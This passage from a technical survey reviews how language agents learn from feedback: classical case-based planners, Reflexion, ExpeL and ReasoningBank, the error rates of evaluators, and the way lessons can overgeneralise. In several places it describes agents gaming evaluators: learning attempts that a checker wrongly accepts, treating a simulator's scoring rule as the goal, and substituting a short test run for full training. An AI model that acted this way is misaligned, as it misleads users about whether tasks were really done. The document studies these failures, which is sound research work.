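Case-based programs reached practical use. Lockheed built one to help staff load a large oven for treating aircraft parts, a job that had depended on a few experienced people because little theory existed to guide it. The program went into regular use in 1990. At General Dynamics, a program that helped engineers select and fit valves on ships handled 20,000 problems in less than a year and cut the cost of dealing with them by about 10%, or $240,000.

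Aamodt and Plaza warn, however, that as a memory inspired by Schank's work grows, the number of indices can grow explosively, because the program files each case under every feature that distinguishes it from others. For this reason, CYRUS, an early program that answered questions about the travels of a US Secretary of State, used only a small vocabulary of indices.

Learned items can even make a program slower than it was before it learned anything. This is the utility problem, which Steven Minton studied in the late 1980s with a planner called PRODIGY. PRODIGY learned rules for directing its search, and it had to check whether each rule applied before it could benefit from it. Minton estimated the value of a rule as

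$$\text{utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{application frequency}) - \text{average match cost}.$$

Suppose a rule saves two seconds when it applies, but applies only once in every 50 checks, and each check takes a tenth of a second. Its utility is $2 \times 0.02 - 0.1 = -0.06$ seconds per check, so the planner would be faster without the rule, even though the rule is correct.

The obvious remedy is to delete items with negative utility. This is fairly safe in a planner like PRODIGY, which can still solve the problem by a longer search. In 1995, Barry Smyth and Mark Keane pointed out that deletion is riskier in a case-based program, where a case may be the only way to solve certain problems. They proposed judging each case by which problems it can solve and whether other cases could replace it. By this measure, a rarely used case may be worth keeping, and a frequently used one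 can be deleted if it has several near-duplicates. Notes in a language agent's context window also add computation, since the model has to process them whether or not they are relevant.

### Causal repair compared with written reflection

CHEF and Reflexion both respond to a failure by changing something and trying again, but they differ at almost every step in between.

| Step | CHEF | Reflexion |
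|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Follows recorded causal links back from the failure | A model writes an explanation based on the log |
| Choosing a repair | Generates several repairs and compares them | The model usually writes down one new plan |
| Testing the repair | Simulates the new plan before storing it as a success | Stores the advice, then runs another trial |
| Finding the note later | By the goals it serves and the problem it avoids | By recency, within one task |

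CHEF's separate list of causal questions for blocked steps is easy to answer for the mug task from *Reflexion*. The blocked step was using the lamp, the condition that blocked it was the absence of a lamp at desk 2, and the agent met that condition because it had moved away from desk 1. These answers trace the failure to the move, whereas the agent, in its reflection, blamed the order of its search.

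Some of the classical programs' advantage came from their environments. When HACKER's basic operation failed, the error message identified the unmet prerequisite, which provided much of the diagnosis. In the simulated house, the agent learned only that nothing had happened. Developers can get the same benefit as HACKER without building a causal model by making an agent's tools report which condition was not met.

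The rest of CHEF's method is harder to reuse because Hammond had to write rules for how soufflés rise, how beef releases liquid and what counts as a bad taste, and CHEF could not diagnose anything outside those rules. A language model can suggest why an online purchase failed even if nobody has written rules for the shop, though its suggestion may be wrong, as many reflections are.

A successful retry does not confirm a diagnosis either, as the mug task showed. A successful simulation in CHEF is better evidence, because the recipe differs from the failed one by a single known change. A developer could get similar evidence from a language agent by changing one thing between trials, but a single success would not be conclusive, because the model's output varies randomly.

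Retrieving notes by recency does little harm when they all concern the same task, but once notes from different tasks accumulate, the latest may be irrelevant to the current task. CHEF retrieves its memory of the fallen soufflé when a request combines a soufflé with fruit, however long ago the failure occurred, and does not retrieve it when the request is for a stir-fry.

### What learning could do to the goals

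HACKER and CHEF receive goals as formulas and store plans separately. Learning therefore mostly changes how they pursue a goal, but the printed examples show that it can change more than that.

In one of Sussman's problems, HACKER has to put blocks A and B side by side on block C. It puts A in the middle of C, which leaves no room for B, and then has to push A towards the edge. After moving A twice in a row, it edits its program, changing the first subgoal from getting A onto C to getting A onto C near the edge. So HACKER does rewrite a goal as a result of experience. The change is harmless because a block near the edge of C is still on C, and the user's overall goal is unchanged.

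CHEF goes further and adds goals. When a user asks for a raspberry soufflé, CHEF recalls the failure with strawberries and adds the goal of avoiding flat batter, which it ranks above the request for raspberries. It finds a soufflé that avoids the problem but none that contains raspberries, so it relaxes that part of the request to any fruit and retrieves the strawberry recipe. It then replaces the strawberries with raspberries during adaptation. The learned goal takes priority over part of the user's request only in the choice of a starting recipe, and the final recipe satisfies both.

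The retrieved recipe also includes steps for its old goals, and CHEF has a procedure for removing them. To turn the strawberry soufflé into one flavoured with kirsch, a cherry spirit, it deletes the step of pulping strawberries and then adds a step for mixing in the kirsch. It can do this because its rules link each ingredient to the steps it requires. A language agent reading a log from an earlier task has only the model's judgement to separate the steps that served the old goal from those that are still useful.

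Neither program deletes a user's goal or changes what a goal means in any of these examples. Learning could refine subgoals, add new goals and change their priority. An auditor could see where an added goal came from, because CHEF's trace records which failed recipe led to it.

But a fixed notation does not guarantee that the formula captures the intended objective. CHEF detected the iodine taste of the fish only because its list of results to avoid included bad tastes. For the soufflé, the user asked for strawberries, but CHEF's search for an alternative to pulping them required only that the dish taste like berries. Strawberry preserves therefore counted as a valid repair, even though the user may have wanted fresh fruit. CHEF chose egg white instead because its rules of thumb rank adding more of an ingredient above replacing one, regardless of what the user wants to eat.

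## Choosing an evaluator and measuring its errors

CHEF compared each simulated dish with a written list of goals, whereas a Reflexion agent relies on its evaluator's verdict. The evaluator gives a false pass when it accepts an attempt that didn't do the task, and a false failure when it rejects one that did.

### Six kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | What the reflecting model learns | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
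|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches | A lucky guess | A right answer in different words |
| Executable test | Which input failed, often with expected and actual output | A fault that no test covers | A test of a detail the user never asked for |
| Hand-written rule | Which rule the attempt broke | A failure the rule doesn't describe | A slow but sound attempt |
| Self-written tests | The same as for other tests | A misreading that program and tests share | A wrong expected output |
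| Model as judge | A criticism in words | A plausible but incomplete answer | An unexpected but valid wording |
| User rating | Whether the user was satisfied | An error the user missed | A complaint about something else |

More detailed feedback from the evaluator makes a reflection easier to write but not necessarily more accurate. Checking against an answer key usually returns only "incorrect", so the model has to guess the cause. A failed test identifies a specific input, which narrows down the possible causes.

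Hand-written rules can work without referring to the goal. The rule Shinn and colleagues wrote for the simulated house doesn't mention task objects such as mugs or lamps, but its 30-action limit would reject a careful search that needed 31 actions. The simulator also signals when a task is complete, which a real house wouldn't do.

Word overlap with a reference answer can be a poor measure of whether a free-text answer is correct. In *REMem* (2026), people marked 71 of 100 answers about long conversations as correct, but a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answers averaged only 0.41. A model used as a judge accepted 74, although it failed to catch some incomplete lists and errors about time.

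User ratings come closest to the intended objective, but they are often sparse and late. A low rating for a ten-step task also doesn't show which step went wrong.

### What 100 accepted programs contain

For the programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues discarded any tests the agent wrote with invalid syntax, but this filter doesn't remove tests that expect the wrong output.

The researchers then compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' own tests. The table restates their rates as counts.

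| Benchmark | Wrong programs per 100 accepted | Correct programs per 100 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 16 | 59 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems, Rust | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 16 | 51 |

About 16% of the MBPP Python programs that passed their tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. At these rates, even if every program had eventually passed its tests, only about 84% would have been correct on MBPP and about 99% on HumanEval. GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of the Python problems on both benchmarks, so the largest possible gain was about 4 percentage points on MBPP and 19 on HumanEval.

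These rates depend on the agent as well as the tests. Let $a$ be the share of attempts that are right, $s$ the probability that the evaluator passes a right attempt (its sensitivity), and $c$ the probability that it fails a wrong one (its specificity). Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-a)(1-c)}{as + (1-a)(1-c)}, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + (1-a)c}.$$

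Suppose $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$. If the agent is right 80% of the time, 5% of passes and 33% of failures are wrong. If it is right only 30% of the time, 34% of passes and 5% of failures are wrong. As tasks get harder, then, passes from the same evaluator become less reliable and failures become more reliable. This may partly explain why false passes were more common on the hardest HumanEval problems in Rust than on the full Python set.

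### How each error affects the loop

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list. Its program correctly returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but one of its tests expects 2. The program fails, and the agent might write, "For lists of even length, I should return the lower of the two middle values." This reflection follows from the test result, but it misstates the task. On the next trial, the agent reads it alongside the real request. A false failure can change what the agent tries to achieve, even if the agent takes no shortcut and reasons correctly from the evidence.

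Now suppose the program does return the lower middle value, but the tests contain only lists of odd length. Every test passes, so the loop ends and the agent submits a wrong program without writing a reflection or using its remaining trials.

A system that also learns from successes can store a false pass in memory. *ReasoningBank* (2025) uses a model judge to label successes and failures, stores lessons from both, and acknowledges that the judge's mistakes may add noise. Such a system could store the incorrect median program as an example of good practice.

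Shinn and colleagues preferred false failures to false passes, because an agent may notice that the test is wrong and keep its program. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined how well models do this by having four of them write ten tests per problem and repair any program that failed. About 89% of the expected outputs in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's HumanEval tests were correct. But one wrong output is enough to reject a correct program, and only 57% of the model's test suites had none.

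The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved after one round of repair. Its first programs solved 94.5%.

| Feedback | Benchmark's tests | Model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail only | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Details of the failed test | 97.0 | 87.2 |

Detailed test feedback helped when the tests were reliable but did much more harm when they weren't. On HumanEval and MBPP, where the models usually succeeded at the first attempt, most of the programs that failed the tests were correct. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, most of the programs that failed were wrong, and GPT-4o gained 3.3 points when it was told only whether its code had passed the tests it wrote.

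The researchers also tried showing the models the values that variables took as the program ran, without any expected outputs. This feedback can't include a wrong expected output, but the model has to detect any errors itself. After two rounds, GPT-4o improved from 76.5% to 79.1% on the stricter version of MBPP, though some other models' scores fell.

### Separating tests from reflection

Shinn and colleagues removed one component at a time on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, with GPT-4 as the backbone model.

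| Self-written tests | Written reflection | Solved | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% | 30 |
| No | Yes | 52% | 26 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 68% | 34 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program was correct, so it kept editing and made harmful changes. With tests but no reflection, it learned of errors from the tests and compiler but made no net progress in fixing them. The researchers concluded that the agent needs tests to detect errors and reflection to work out repairs.

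That reading is reasonable, but each step in the table is a difference of only four problems, which could easily be chance. The ablation also has no condition in which the agent ignored its failed program and wrote new ones until one passed. The results support the narrower claim that reflecting without a usable verdict can be worse than keeping the first attempt.

### When the answer key decides when to stop

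Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that some reported gains from self-correction came from using the answer key to decide when to stop. If the loop ends as soon as the answer is right, the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its score can only rise or stay the same.

They tested this on school math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA) and the same 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues used. In one condition, the answer key was used to determine when to stop, and in the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages correct, and the last column shows the results after two rounds.

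| Model | Questions | First answer | Key decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The criticism clearly applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments, where the agent reflected only when its answer didn't exactly match the answer key. But it doesn't undermine every comparison in them. For example, the 8-point gain from adding a reflection to the last trajectory is the difference between two conditions that both used the key.

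The household experiments used the hand-written rule and the simulator's completion signal, so the criticism doesn't apply to them in the same way. The review *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classed both the household and programming experiments as fair uses of outside feedback.

Sources disagree about whether Reflexion's programming experiments used the benchmark's hidden tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues write that Reflexion checked programs against these tests before repairing them. If so, correct programs would have escaped repair, and false failures would have done less harm than in practice. Shinn and colleagues describe a loop that uses only self-written tests, and they present the results as eligible for a benchmark measure that does not allow hidden tests.

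Huang and colleagues accept feedback from tests, search engines, calculators and users as legitimate. Kamoi and colleagues likewise found that models can usually correct their mistakes when given reliable outside feedback, and they concluded that the bottleneck is producing that feedback. They also asked whether the outside information could have improved the first attempt. A search engine could have, so a fair comparison has to provide it from the start. This matters less for a code interpreter, which has little to run until the model has written a program.

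Answer keys have a legitimate use in agents that carry lessons between tasks. A developer can use old questions with known answers to produce lessons for new questions without them. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them, but that objection applies to retries on the same question, not to this use.

### Newer models

Models still often make their answers worse when they revise without new evidence. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Zhang separates two rates. The harm rate $H$ is the share of right answers that revision spoils, and the recovery rate $V$ is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If the initial accuracy is $A_0$,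 the change is

$$\Delta = (1 - A_0)V - A_0H.$$

Revision raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy $A_0$ is below $V/(V+H)$, where $V$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and $H$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 points. At those rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about 8 points.

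Stronger models are better at correcting themselves when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked models for true-or-false values that satisfy logical formulas, which a model can check by substituting the values. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong on this task, compared with up to 13.25% on general reasoning and expert questions, where gains were smaller or absent. These results make the title of Huang and colleagues' paper too broad for 2026, though Kamoi and colleagues had already made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than solving.

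Current models still write incomplete software tests, although software would seem to be such a task. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents written specifications for 165 applications and asked for full test suites. They ran the tests on a correct version of each application and on versions with planted faults, an average of 74 per application.

| Model | Tests that the correct version passed | Planted faults that the tests caught |
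|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |

In one application, a command was supposed to accept several file paths, but a planted fault made it ignore the second. Claude Opus 5 tested both paths and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one. Giving agents a working copy of the application didn't improve their scores, so unclear specifications are unlikely to be the main problem.

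Most individual tests are now correct, but false passes remain a serious risk. False failures also remain, because a suite of 500 tests with a 4% error rate contains 20 that would reject a correct program. An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to catch than the planted faults, because an agent that misreads a requirement may repeat the misreading in its tests.

Agents that write more tests don't necessarily solve more problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied agents fixing 500 reported software problems. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%. Prompting four models to write more or fewer tests changed the number of problems each solved by at most 13, and none of the differences was statistically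 significant. The test files contained more statements that print values than check them, which suggests that agents often use tests to see what a program does rather than to decide whether it is correct.

Who writes the tests may matter more than how many there are. *ExecCritic* (2026) supports generating tests independently and keeping them fixed while the program is repaired. This prevents an agent from passing by rewriting a test, though an independent test can still be wrong.

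### Estimating the error rates before storing lessons

Overall agreement with people can hide the error that matters, which is accepting wrong answers. In *REMem*, the judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 answers. It accepted 69 of the 71 right answers, but also 5 of the 29 wrong ones (17%). With so few wrong answers in the sample, the true rate of accepting them could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 35%.

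*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from answers that both people and the judge have scored, then correcting the judge's pass rate. If the judge passes a share $p$ of new attempts, the share that is really right is

$$a = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Suppose the *REMem* judge passed 60% of a harder batch. With $s = 69/71$ and $c = 24/29$, about 53% of the answers would be right, and 13% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 7% in the original sample. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both batches, which may not be true. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) compared judges with three human annotators on 150 answers and found 91.3% agreement, with the disagreements concentrated in questions about time.

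A developer can estimate the rates for a new agent as follows:

1. Write down what counts as success from the user's request, without consulting the evaluator's rules.
2. Run the agent on a sample of real tasks with an empty memory, and keep every attempt with its verdict.
3. Draw random samples of passes and failures separately, perhaps 50 of each, and cover every common type of task.
4. Ask people to label the attempts without seeing the verdicts. Use at least two people where success is a matter of judgement, and record how often they disagree.
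5. Calculate the share of passes that are wrong and the share of failures that are right, with confidence intervals. Even if none of 50 passes is wrong, the true rate could be about 6%. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, weight the two samples by how often the evaluator passes and fails attempts overall.
6. If the evaluator consists of tests, also run them on a program known to be correct and on copies with planted faults.
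7. Decide which verdicts are reliable enough to produce a lesson. If a third of failures are false, 300 stored reflections will include about 100 that explain a fault that didn't exist. A second evaluator could confirm failures first, or the software could mark the notes as unverified.
8. Measure again when the tasks, model or evaluator change, and after the memory has grown. The agent's accuracy affects both rates, and an agent may also learn to produce attempts that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

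## Turning attempts into lessons for other tasks

While Reflexion's notes apply to a single task, ExpeL (short for experiential learning) turns attempts at a set of training tasks into lessons for tasks the agent hasn't seen. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare this to a student who retries practice problems many times and then gets one attempt at each exam question.

### How ExpeL writes its lessons

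ExpeL first runs Reflexion on the training tasks, with up to three retries each, and stores every trajectory, successful or failed. When a retry succeeds, ExpeL has both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task.

GPT-4 then reads the trajectories in batches. Some batches pair a failure with a success on the same task, so the model can look for the difference that mattered. Others contain up to eight successes from different tasks, so it can look for good habits they share. With each batch, the model also sees the current list of lessons and may make up to four changes to it:

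- **ADD** puts a new lesson on the list with a count of two.
- **EDIT** rewrites a lesson and raises its count by one.
- **UPVOTE** raises the count of a lesson that the model finds relevant.
- **DOWNVOTE** lowers the count of a lesson that contradicts or duplicates another.

ExpeL keeps a count for each lesson and deletes the lesson when its count reaches zero. The researchers added the counts because even a successful attempt can include poor choices that lead to bad advice. But a count records only how often GPT-4 agreed with a lesson while reading trajectories, not whether the lesson improved results.

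The prompt calls for general, high-level rules and forbids any mention of the trials behind them. *ExpHarness* (2026) contains a close variant with the same prohibition.

On a new task, ExpeL gives the agent the whole list of lessons and the successful trajectories whose task descriptions most resemble the new one (six for HotpotQA, two each for ALFWorld and WebShop).

### Lessons compared with retrieved examples

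The agent used GPT-3.5. The researchers trained it on half of each benchmark, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Agent | HotpotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 28 | 40 |
| Retrieved trajectories only | 31 | 55 |
| Lessons only | 36 | 50 |
| ExpeL, with both | 39 | 59 |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 40 | 54 |

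With a single attempt per test task, ExpeL roughly matched Reflexion on HotpotQA and beat it on ALFWorld. But it had already attempted tasks from the other half of each benchmark, so the two methods didn't use equal effort. On WebShop, lessons alone (37%) did about as well as trajectories alone (38%).

Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that household tasks depend on exact commands, which a trajectory shows, while question answering depends more on general guidance about how to search. The results for different household tasks partly support this. On tasks such as examining a mug with a desk lamp, the agent solved none with lessons alone, 17% with trajectories alone and 39% with both. But on cleaning tasks, lessons alone did best, solving 87% compared with 74% for both. Each category contains only a few tasks.

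In ExpeL's ablations on HotpotQA, the agent's score depended on where the lessons came from. Ten rules that the researchers wrote by hand after studying the agent's mistakes raised its score from 28% to 32%. Lessons written by GPT-3.5 also brought it to 32%, and lessons written by GPT-4 brought it to 39%. When GPT-4 also read the agent's reflections while writing the lessons, the score fell to 29%, possibly because some reflections contained invented details. Reflections therefore help ExpeL produce successful attempts but are a poor source of lessons.

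The choice of trajectories also matters. On ALFWorld, randomly chosen successful trajectories raised the score from 40% to 42.5%, while successful trajectories from similar tasks raised it to 59%. These are overall scores, so finding out whether an agent acts on a particular lesson requires experiments that alter the notes.

### A transfer test with a different scoring rule

The researchers also moved lessons from HotpotQA to FEVER, where an agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. GPT-4 rewrote the lessons as a paragraph of advice for the new task. ReAct alone scored 63%. With the advice it scored 65%, or 70% if GPT-4 had been given a few worked FEVER examples for the rewrite.

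One HotpotQA lesson suggests that when searches fail, the answer may be in what the agent has already read. In one example, the question was which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939. The ReAct agent wrongly answered that no information was available. The ExpeL agent reviewed its earlier results and made an educated guess, which was correct.

The advice to guess rather than answer "unknown" is good under HotpotQA's scoring rule, because a best guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average, while "unknown" earns nothing. In FEVER, however, "not enough information" is a valid answer. If that answer is right with probability $q$, guessing "supports" or "refutes" is better only when the guess's probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $q$.

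The same advice appears in the FEVER paragraph, though that paragraph ends with a reminder that there may not be enough information. The higher overall score suggests that the paragraph's advice helped as a whole, but we can't tell from the score whether the repeated sentence made the agent too willing to guess.

### ReasoningBank: learning without an answer key

ExpeL learns from training tasks with known outcomes. In *ReasoningBank*, tasks arrive one at a time without answers, and the agent's own backbone model judges whether each attempt succeeded. The model then explains why the attempt worked, or what went wrong and how to prevent it. It may write up to three lessons per attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. The lessons must not mention specific websites or queries.

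For each new task, the software finds the past task with the most similar description and adds the titles and contents of that task's lessons to the system prompt. At every step, the agent must state whether it will use each lesson. In one task, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without stored lessons, it looked only at recent orders and gave the latest date, but with them it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

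The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites for shopping, administration, software projects and forums. The table shows the percentage of 684 tasks solved. The workflows are routines extracted from successful attempts.

| Model | No memory | Past trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.8 |
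| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 |

ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 500 reported software problems from 54.0% to 57.4%, and the agent needed fewer steps. In one comparison, the agent used only about 4% more tokens per task than it did without memory, including the tokens used to judge attempts and write lessons.

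Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. But adding failures to the workflow memory lowered the score from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a workflow from a failed attempt still looks like a routine to follow.

The judge labelled only 72.7% of the shopping attempts correctly. When the researchers simulated judges of varying accuracy, the agent did about equally well with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with perfect labels. Advice such as checking the full order history may help even if the judge mislabelled the attempt it came from. A lesson about what counts as finishing a task probably depends more on a correct label.

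The agent solved fewer shopping tasks with lessons from four past tasks (44.4%) than with lessons from one (49.7%).

The last column of the table comes from a variant in which the agent attempts each task five times and the model compares the attempts before writing lessons. The table gives the success rate of one attempt chosen at random. When the model instead picked the best of the five attempts on the shopping tasks, the score was 55.1%, compared with 52.4% when it drew lessons from each attempt separately and 42.2% when it had no memory.

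### How general a lesson should be

*METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) builds lessons directly from reflections. It runs an agent on small batches of training tasks, collects reflections on the failures and has a model merge those reflections into a list of instructions. It keeps the new list only if the agent does better with it on the batch and a few other tasks.

On HotpotQA, one early instruction was to include a person's profession when searching for them. If a later reflection suggests adding the release date when searching for a film, the model may merge the two into advice to add identifying details when searching for any entity. The researchers warn that such general advice could be too vague for a weaker model to apply. In their experiments, larger batches led to more general instructions. This usually helped GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 did best with batches of one task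 in two of three settings.

The instructions raised a GPT-4 agent's score on HotpotQA from 19.6% to 35.0%. The researchers had selected questions that the agent usually failed at first but could answer after reflecting, and this selection favours a method based on reflections.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between six coding benchmarks and also found that general lessons worked best. For each benchmark, GPT-5 mini could draw only on memories from the other benchmarks. Within three attempts, it solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with raw trajectories, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with lessons in ReasoningBank's format. The lessons mostly helped with working habits, such as inspecting files first and testing small changes. Raw trajectories sometimes led the agent to copy commands that didn't work in the new setting.

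Raw experience can transfer well too. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), trajectories from other types of household task raised success on ALFWorld from 47.1% to 59.9%. One likely reason is that all ALFWorld tasks use the same commands, while coding benchmarks differ in languages and tools.

### From one failed trial to a lesson

Zhao, Huang and colleagues include a failed attempt at a task described earlier in this report, examining a mug with a desk lamp. The ReAct agent finds the mug on shelf 2 but doesn't pick it up. It goes to desk 1, switches on the lamp and tries to examine the mug, but nothing happens. It then tries to open, lift and move the mug.

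The ExpeL agent takes the mug from the shelf, carries it to the lamp and switches the lamp on. The simulator immediately marks the task as solved. The agent never gives a command to examine the mug, so the simulator appears to check only that the lamp is on while the agent holds the mug.

The closest lesson in ExpeL's printed list is to physically interact with an item instead of just thinking about examining it. This doesn't address the failure, because the agent tried several physical actions but never the right one. The table gives three notes that a model could write instead, and what might happen if the next task is to check the mug for cracks.

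| Note | Text | Effect on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | "I never picked up mug 1. Next time I will take it from shelf 2 and then use the lamp on desk 1." | None, because Reflexion doesn't carry it over |
| Over-general lesson | "To examine something, pick it up and switch on a lamp. The task is then complete." | The agent may stop without looking for cracks |
| Well-scoped lesson | "In this simulator, if the task is to examine an object with the desk lamp, pick it up before using the lamp. The simulator then marks the task as solved, even if I haven't looked at the object." | None, if the agent respects the stated scope |

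*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives a precise account of what is wrong with the over-general lesson. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the agent's history $H$ justifies the advice, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ claims to cover. The writer has overgeneralised if

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that the note covers at least one situation that the history doesn't justify. Here, the history covers lamp tasks in one simulator, but the note covers every request to examine something.

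An agent can also overgeneralise when it reads a note, by applying it outside its stated scope. A developer can fix an overbroad note by rewriting it, but rewriting won't help if the agent ignores the limits a note already states.

Both errors occur in practice. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a stored lesson from a simulated science laboratory that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary in tasks about changing a substance's state. This lesson is too broad because freezing water is also a change of state and doesn't require a heat source.

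Kim and colleagues describe an agent that misread a lesson it had retrieved. The agent had to improve a maze-solving program and produce five trained models. The lesson was sensible advice about checking that the necessary files exist before an experiment. The agent used this advice about preparation to lower its standard for finishing the task, justifying a short test run in place of full training, and failed.

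### What a lesson leaves out

None of these experiments shows that generalising turns a scoring rule into an aim that an agent pursues in other tasks, but there is a good argument that this is the step where it could happen.

A trial is evidence only that an action scored well on a particular task, under particular conditions, with a particular evaluator. A general lesson drawn from it often includes the action but omits the task, conditions and evaluator.

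| What the lesson drops | In the lamp example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Examining a mug with the desk lamp | The agent applies the advice when a user wants information about the mug |
| The conditions | The agent can carry the mug but not the lamp | The agent tries to lift a heavy object instead of moving a lamp to it |
| The evaluator | The simulator checks that the lamp is on while the agent holds the mug | The agent treats passing this check as the meaning of "examine" |

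A lesson that leaves out its conditions mainly makes the agent less competent, but one that leaves out the evaluator can change what the agent counts as success. For example, "the simulator then marks the task as solved" describes a scoring rule. Shortening it to "the task is then complete" turns it into a claim about the goal, and a reader can no longer tell that it came from the simulator's scoring.

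MetaReflection's instructions for HotpotQA show how small this change can be. One instruction warns that even a technically correct answer may be marked wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer, so a reader can see that it concerns marking. Another recommends direct, concise answers in language that matches the question. Gupta and colleagues describe this instruction as tuned to the dataset's "overly strict rubric", but it reads like general advice about good answers. An agent that followed it might give a two-word answer to a user who wanted an explanation.

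The usual checks would not catch such a lesson. In ExpeL, GPT-4 may upvote it because it fits many successful trajectories. MetaReflection would keep it because it raises the score. The system in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) can wait for two matching episodes before it writes a rule, but both episodes may use the same evaluator. More trials with the same scoring rule give no evidence about tasks with a different one. A test that changes the scoring rule, like the move to FEVER, is more informative.

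A reflection poses less of this risk. It may lead the agent to exploit the current evaluator, but it isn't carried over to the next task.

The problem may be uncommon. Most of ExpeL's printed lessons are about methods, such as keeping track of places already searched, and several of its shopping lessons are reminders to check each product against the user's request. The new task is also in the context window, and a capable model may give it priority over old advice. As with the earlier success note, the agent may also simply be mistaken about what completes the task.

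Developers can reduce the risk by storing the missing information. The lesson format in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has a field for the type of task and the condition that should trigger the advice. A similar field could record how the evaluator measured success. ReasoningBank already stores the original task and trajectory with each lesson, which helps a reviewer trace it, but the agent sees only the title and advice. The stricter prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) allows a lesson only if an observed result, not just a score, links the agent's choice to progress or to avoiding an error.

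It is still uncertain whether stating a lesson's scope improves its use on new tasks. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that narrowing the scope of some harmful lessons repaired them while keeping their useful content. *After the Fix* (2026) treats the wider question as open and proposes a test that compares the same rules in three forms: unchanged, with a generic reminder to check the new task, and with specific conditions for each rule. Comparing the last two forms would show whether the specific conditions help or merely make the agent more cautious.

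## Maintaining a playbook during deployment

ExpeL finishes its list of lessons before the agent starts on new tasks. A deployed agent has to update its lessons between tasks, often without knowing whether its last answer was right. It can do this by keeping a playbook, a single growing document that it reads and revises as it works.

### Solve, then curate

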